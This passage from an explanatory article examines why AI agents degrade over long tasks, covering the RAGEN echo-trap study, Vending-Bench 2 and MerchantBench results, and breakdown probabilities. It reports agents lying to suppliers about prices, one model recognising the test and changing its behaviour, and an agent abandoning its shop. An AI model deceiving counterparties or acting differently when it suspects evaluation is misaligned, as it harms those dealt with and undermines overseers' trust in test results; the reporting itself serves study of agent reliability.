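where R is the reward. Training raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive score and lowers it for those with a negative score. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 attempts end in the same loop, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

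In *RAGEN*, Zihan Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how this kind of training can go wrong. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on simple games, including a two-armed slot machine, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Frozen Lake. The model wrote its reasoning before acting, and in games with several turns the researchers scored the whole episode. The model made 16 attempts from each starting position, with at most five turns per attempt.

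The model improved at first and its reasoning varied, but in many training runs the reasoning later converged on a few stock phrases and performance collapsed. Wang's team calls this the echo trap. Training rewarded whatever wording happened to accompany early successes, so later attempts became more alike and gave the model less variation to learn from.

Training showed three warning signs. The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often narrowed before the average reward fell. The model's output became less random. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each change to the weights, spiked, and training usually did not recover afterwards. Average reward alone is a poor warning sign because it can still be rising when the spread has begun to shrink.

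The main remedy was to train only on the starting positions where the outcomes of the 16 attempts varied most. Wang's team also removed the usual penalty for departing from the original model, and let training raise the probability of successful actions by more than it could lower the probability of failed ones. These changes, combined with a second network that estimates the expected reward, delayed or prevented collapse in their games. Using varied starting positions and making fresh attempts after each update also helped.

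This collapse happens over training updates, not over the steps of an episode. It produces a policy that begins every episode with a narrow repertoire, which is the bias that the third explanation describes. Reinforcement learning can thus stop an agent from misreading its history but leave it with a fixed habit instead. The *RAGEN* model was tiny, and the companies that train large models watch for such failures, so the experiment shows a risk of the method rather than a property of current models.

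Two other limits apply to models of any size. First, a model learns to recover only from mistakes that occur in training. If its training episodes end after 200 steps, it has never seen a history 2,000 steps long. Second, a single reward at the end of a long episode gives little information about any one action. An agent that wastes ten steps in a loop and then succeeds gets the same reward as one that never looped, unless training penalises extra steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds this problem throughout. Researchers increasingly score individual steps, but Chen and colleagues warn that the scores used in training and testing may share the same wrong assumptions about progress.

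### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best public evidence on current models comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to the vending simulation described earlier. The agent has to keep the business going for a year. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, switch terms or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version. Its score is its final bank balance.

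A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A slide in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) gives the length as about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other well-known agent benchmarks it lists.

Andon Labs report that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of degradation. Their published figures support this. Each result is an average of five runs with an undefined ± figure. If one of the five runs had collapsed and ended with its starting $500, the standard error for an average of m would be at least (m − 500)/4, even if the other four runs had ended with identical balances. The standard deviation would be more than twice as large.

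| Model | Average balance | Reported ± | Smallest possible ± with one run at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $3,754 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $2,670 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $2,609 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $2,280 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | $2,137 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | $1,711 |

The reported figure is below the minimum in every row and for the other four models in the top ten. So none of these models had a run that broke down in the first weeks and never recovered, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run did in the original simulation. This holds whether ± stands for the standard error or the standard deviation. The calculation doesn't rule out a breakdown in the autumn, because the agent would keep the money it had already made.

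Newer models do not always score higher on Vending-Bench. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 $10,537, but Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had already described Opus 4.8 as a step back in performance.

A low balance does not necessarily mean that an agent broke down. In November, Andon Labs reported on Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that complaining customers were exam questions. It kept running the business, but timidly, bargaining weakly and placing orders too small for the wholesale discount.

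The misconduct that Andon Labs found also shows how different these agents are from the ones that wrote to the FBI. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its last distributor's prices. On day 303 of another, Grok 4.7 misquoted one wholesaler's price to get a better offer from a second. Both agents lied, but they did so to pursue the goal in their instructions, and they were still using their records accurately many months into the episode.

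Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Most of that gap probably reflects ordinary business decisions rather than degeneration, but we can't determine how much each contributes from the final balance alone.

### Shops that fall quiet

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a second simulation from July 2026, shows more trouble, partly because its designers looked at what agents did each month. Each agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, with products, suppliers and demand taken from a large Chinese wholesale site. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan and a deposit of 1,000, and can list up to 50 products. It pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders, but its own payment, along with any refund or bad review, comes later. It can act twice a day.

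The study tested eight models in two harnesses, with three runs each. One harness, ReAct, adds little beyond the shop's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, also provides planning, code execution and a lasting memory. For comparison, three people with no experience of online selling also ran the shop, as did a simple program that removed poor products each day and replaced them using a market report.

The people ended with 217,610 yuan on average, and the best combination of model and harness with 59,460 yuan, 27.3% of the people's average. The simple program made 24,480 yuan, more than 6 of the 16 combinations did.

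Shi and colleagues measured whether an agent keeps working by the share of its chances to act in which it used at least one tool. They scored each run on its worst 30-day stretch. The people and the program scored 100%.

| Model | ReAct: final assets (yuan) | ReAct: worst 30 days | Hermes: final assets (yuan) | Hermes: worst 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40,890 | 99.4% | 52,930 | 66.1% |
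| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31,890 | 45.0% | 35,560 | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20,660 | 11.1% | 59,460 | 22.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25,730 | 53.3% | 42,320 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,560 | 30.6% | 16,710 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24,990 | 10.6% | 23,960 | 17.8% |

Many agents acted less often as the year went on. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of its chances to act in the first quarter and 23% in the last. Its actions also became less varied: checks on suppliers grew from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, while it did little to find products, change prices or work out what was going wrong. This model, released in 2026, therefore showed one of the listed degenerate forms, a needlessly small set of actions.

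Inactivity is sometimes harmless, because a well-stocked shop can run by itself for some days. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes had the highest average earnings, although in its worst month it acted at only about a fifth of its opportunities. Its earnings varied widely across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct acted at almost every opportunity and its earnings varied by only 3.3%, but it earned less.

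In one run, a Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and then did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act, although it still had useful options. In another, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. It wrote this belief into its memory and went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Demand for each product in the simulation is independent, so every removal only lost sales.

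The agent shrank the shop further and further, for a reason it had written in its notes. Like Gemini's search for the tea in Pokémon, this fits the misread-evidence explanation better than the copying explanation, although nobody edited the notes to see whether the agent would stop. A Qwen3.7-Max agent recovered from an error about the date. It stopped filling empty slots on day 282 because it wrongly remembered day 285 as the end, and it corrected itself once day 285 had passed.

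Averaged over the eight models, final assets were 53.3% higher with the Hermes harness than with ReAct. Chen and colleagues similarly concluded from their survey that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish. However, Hermes did not make agents more persistent. The average share for the worst 30 days was 39% with Hermes and 43% with ReAct, so its memory and planning tools seem to have improved agents' decisions more than their persistence.

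Every model in *MerchantBench* now has a newer successor. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and early testers at Latent.Space (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one thread. They had used more than 20 billion tokens on practical work, far more than any benchmark run, but they reported an impression and did not count failures.

### Rarer, or gone?

A model that fails less often per step can still fail as often per episode, because people give better models longer tasks. The table shows the chance that an episode contains a breakdown, assuming the agent is equally likely to break down at each step and never recovers once it does.

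| Length of episode | Hazard of 0.1% per step | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 steps | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| 20,000 steps | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

Short benchmarks can hide this risk. A hazard that spoils 5% of runs with 175 turns would spoil 44% of runs with 2,000.

Five runs are also too few to show that a problem has gone. A model that breaks down in 45% of its runs still has a 5% chance of getting through five in a row without a breakdown. The clean results in Vending-Bench 2 therefore rule out the frequent collapses of 2025 for each of the top models, but not a breakdown in one run out of ten. Pooling the models gives a tighter limit, but treats them as one. The ten leaders had no early collapse in 50 runs between them, which puts the average chance of one below about 6% with 95% confidence.

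Recovering from loops could matter more than further reducing how often agents enter them. Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance per step of entering a loop and, once in it, a 10% chance per step of leaving. Over 20,000 steps it will enter about two loops and lose about 20 steps in total, or 0.1% of the episode. If it could not leave, it would have an 86% chance of getting stuck for the rest of the episode. The agent that mistook the end date shows that current models can recover when they see clear evidence that they are wrong. The agent that emptied its shop saw no such clear evidence, only slightly lower sales each time.
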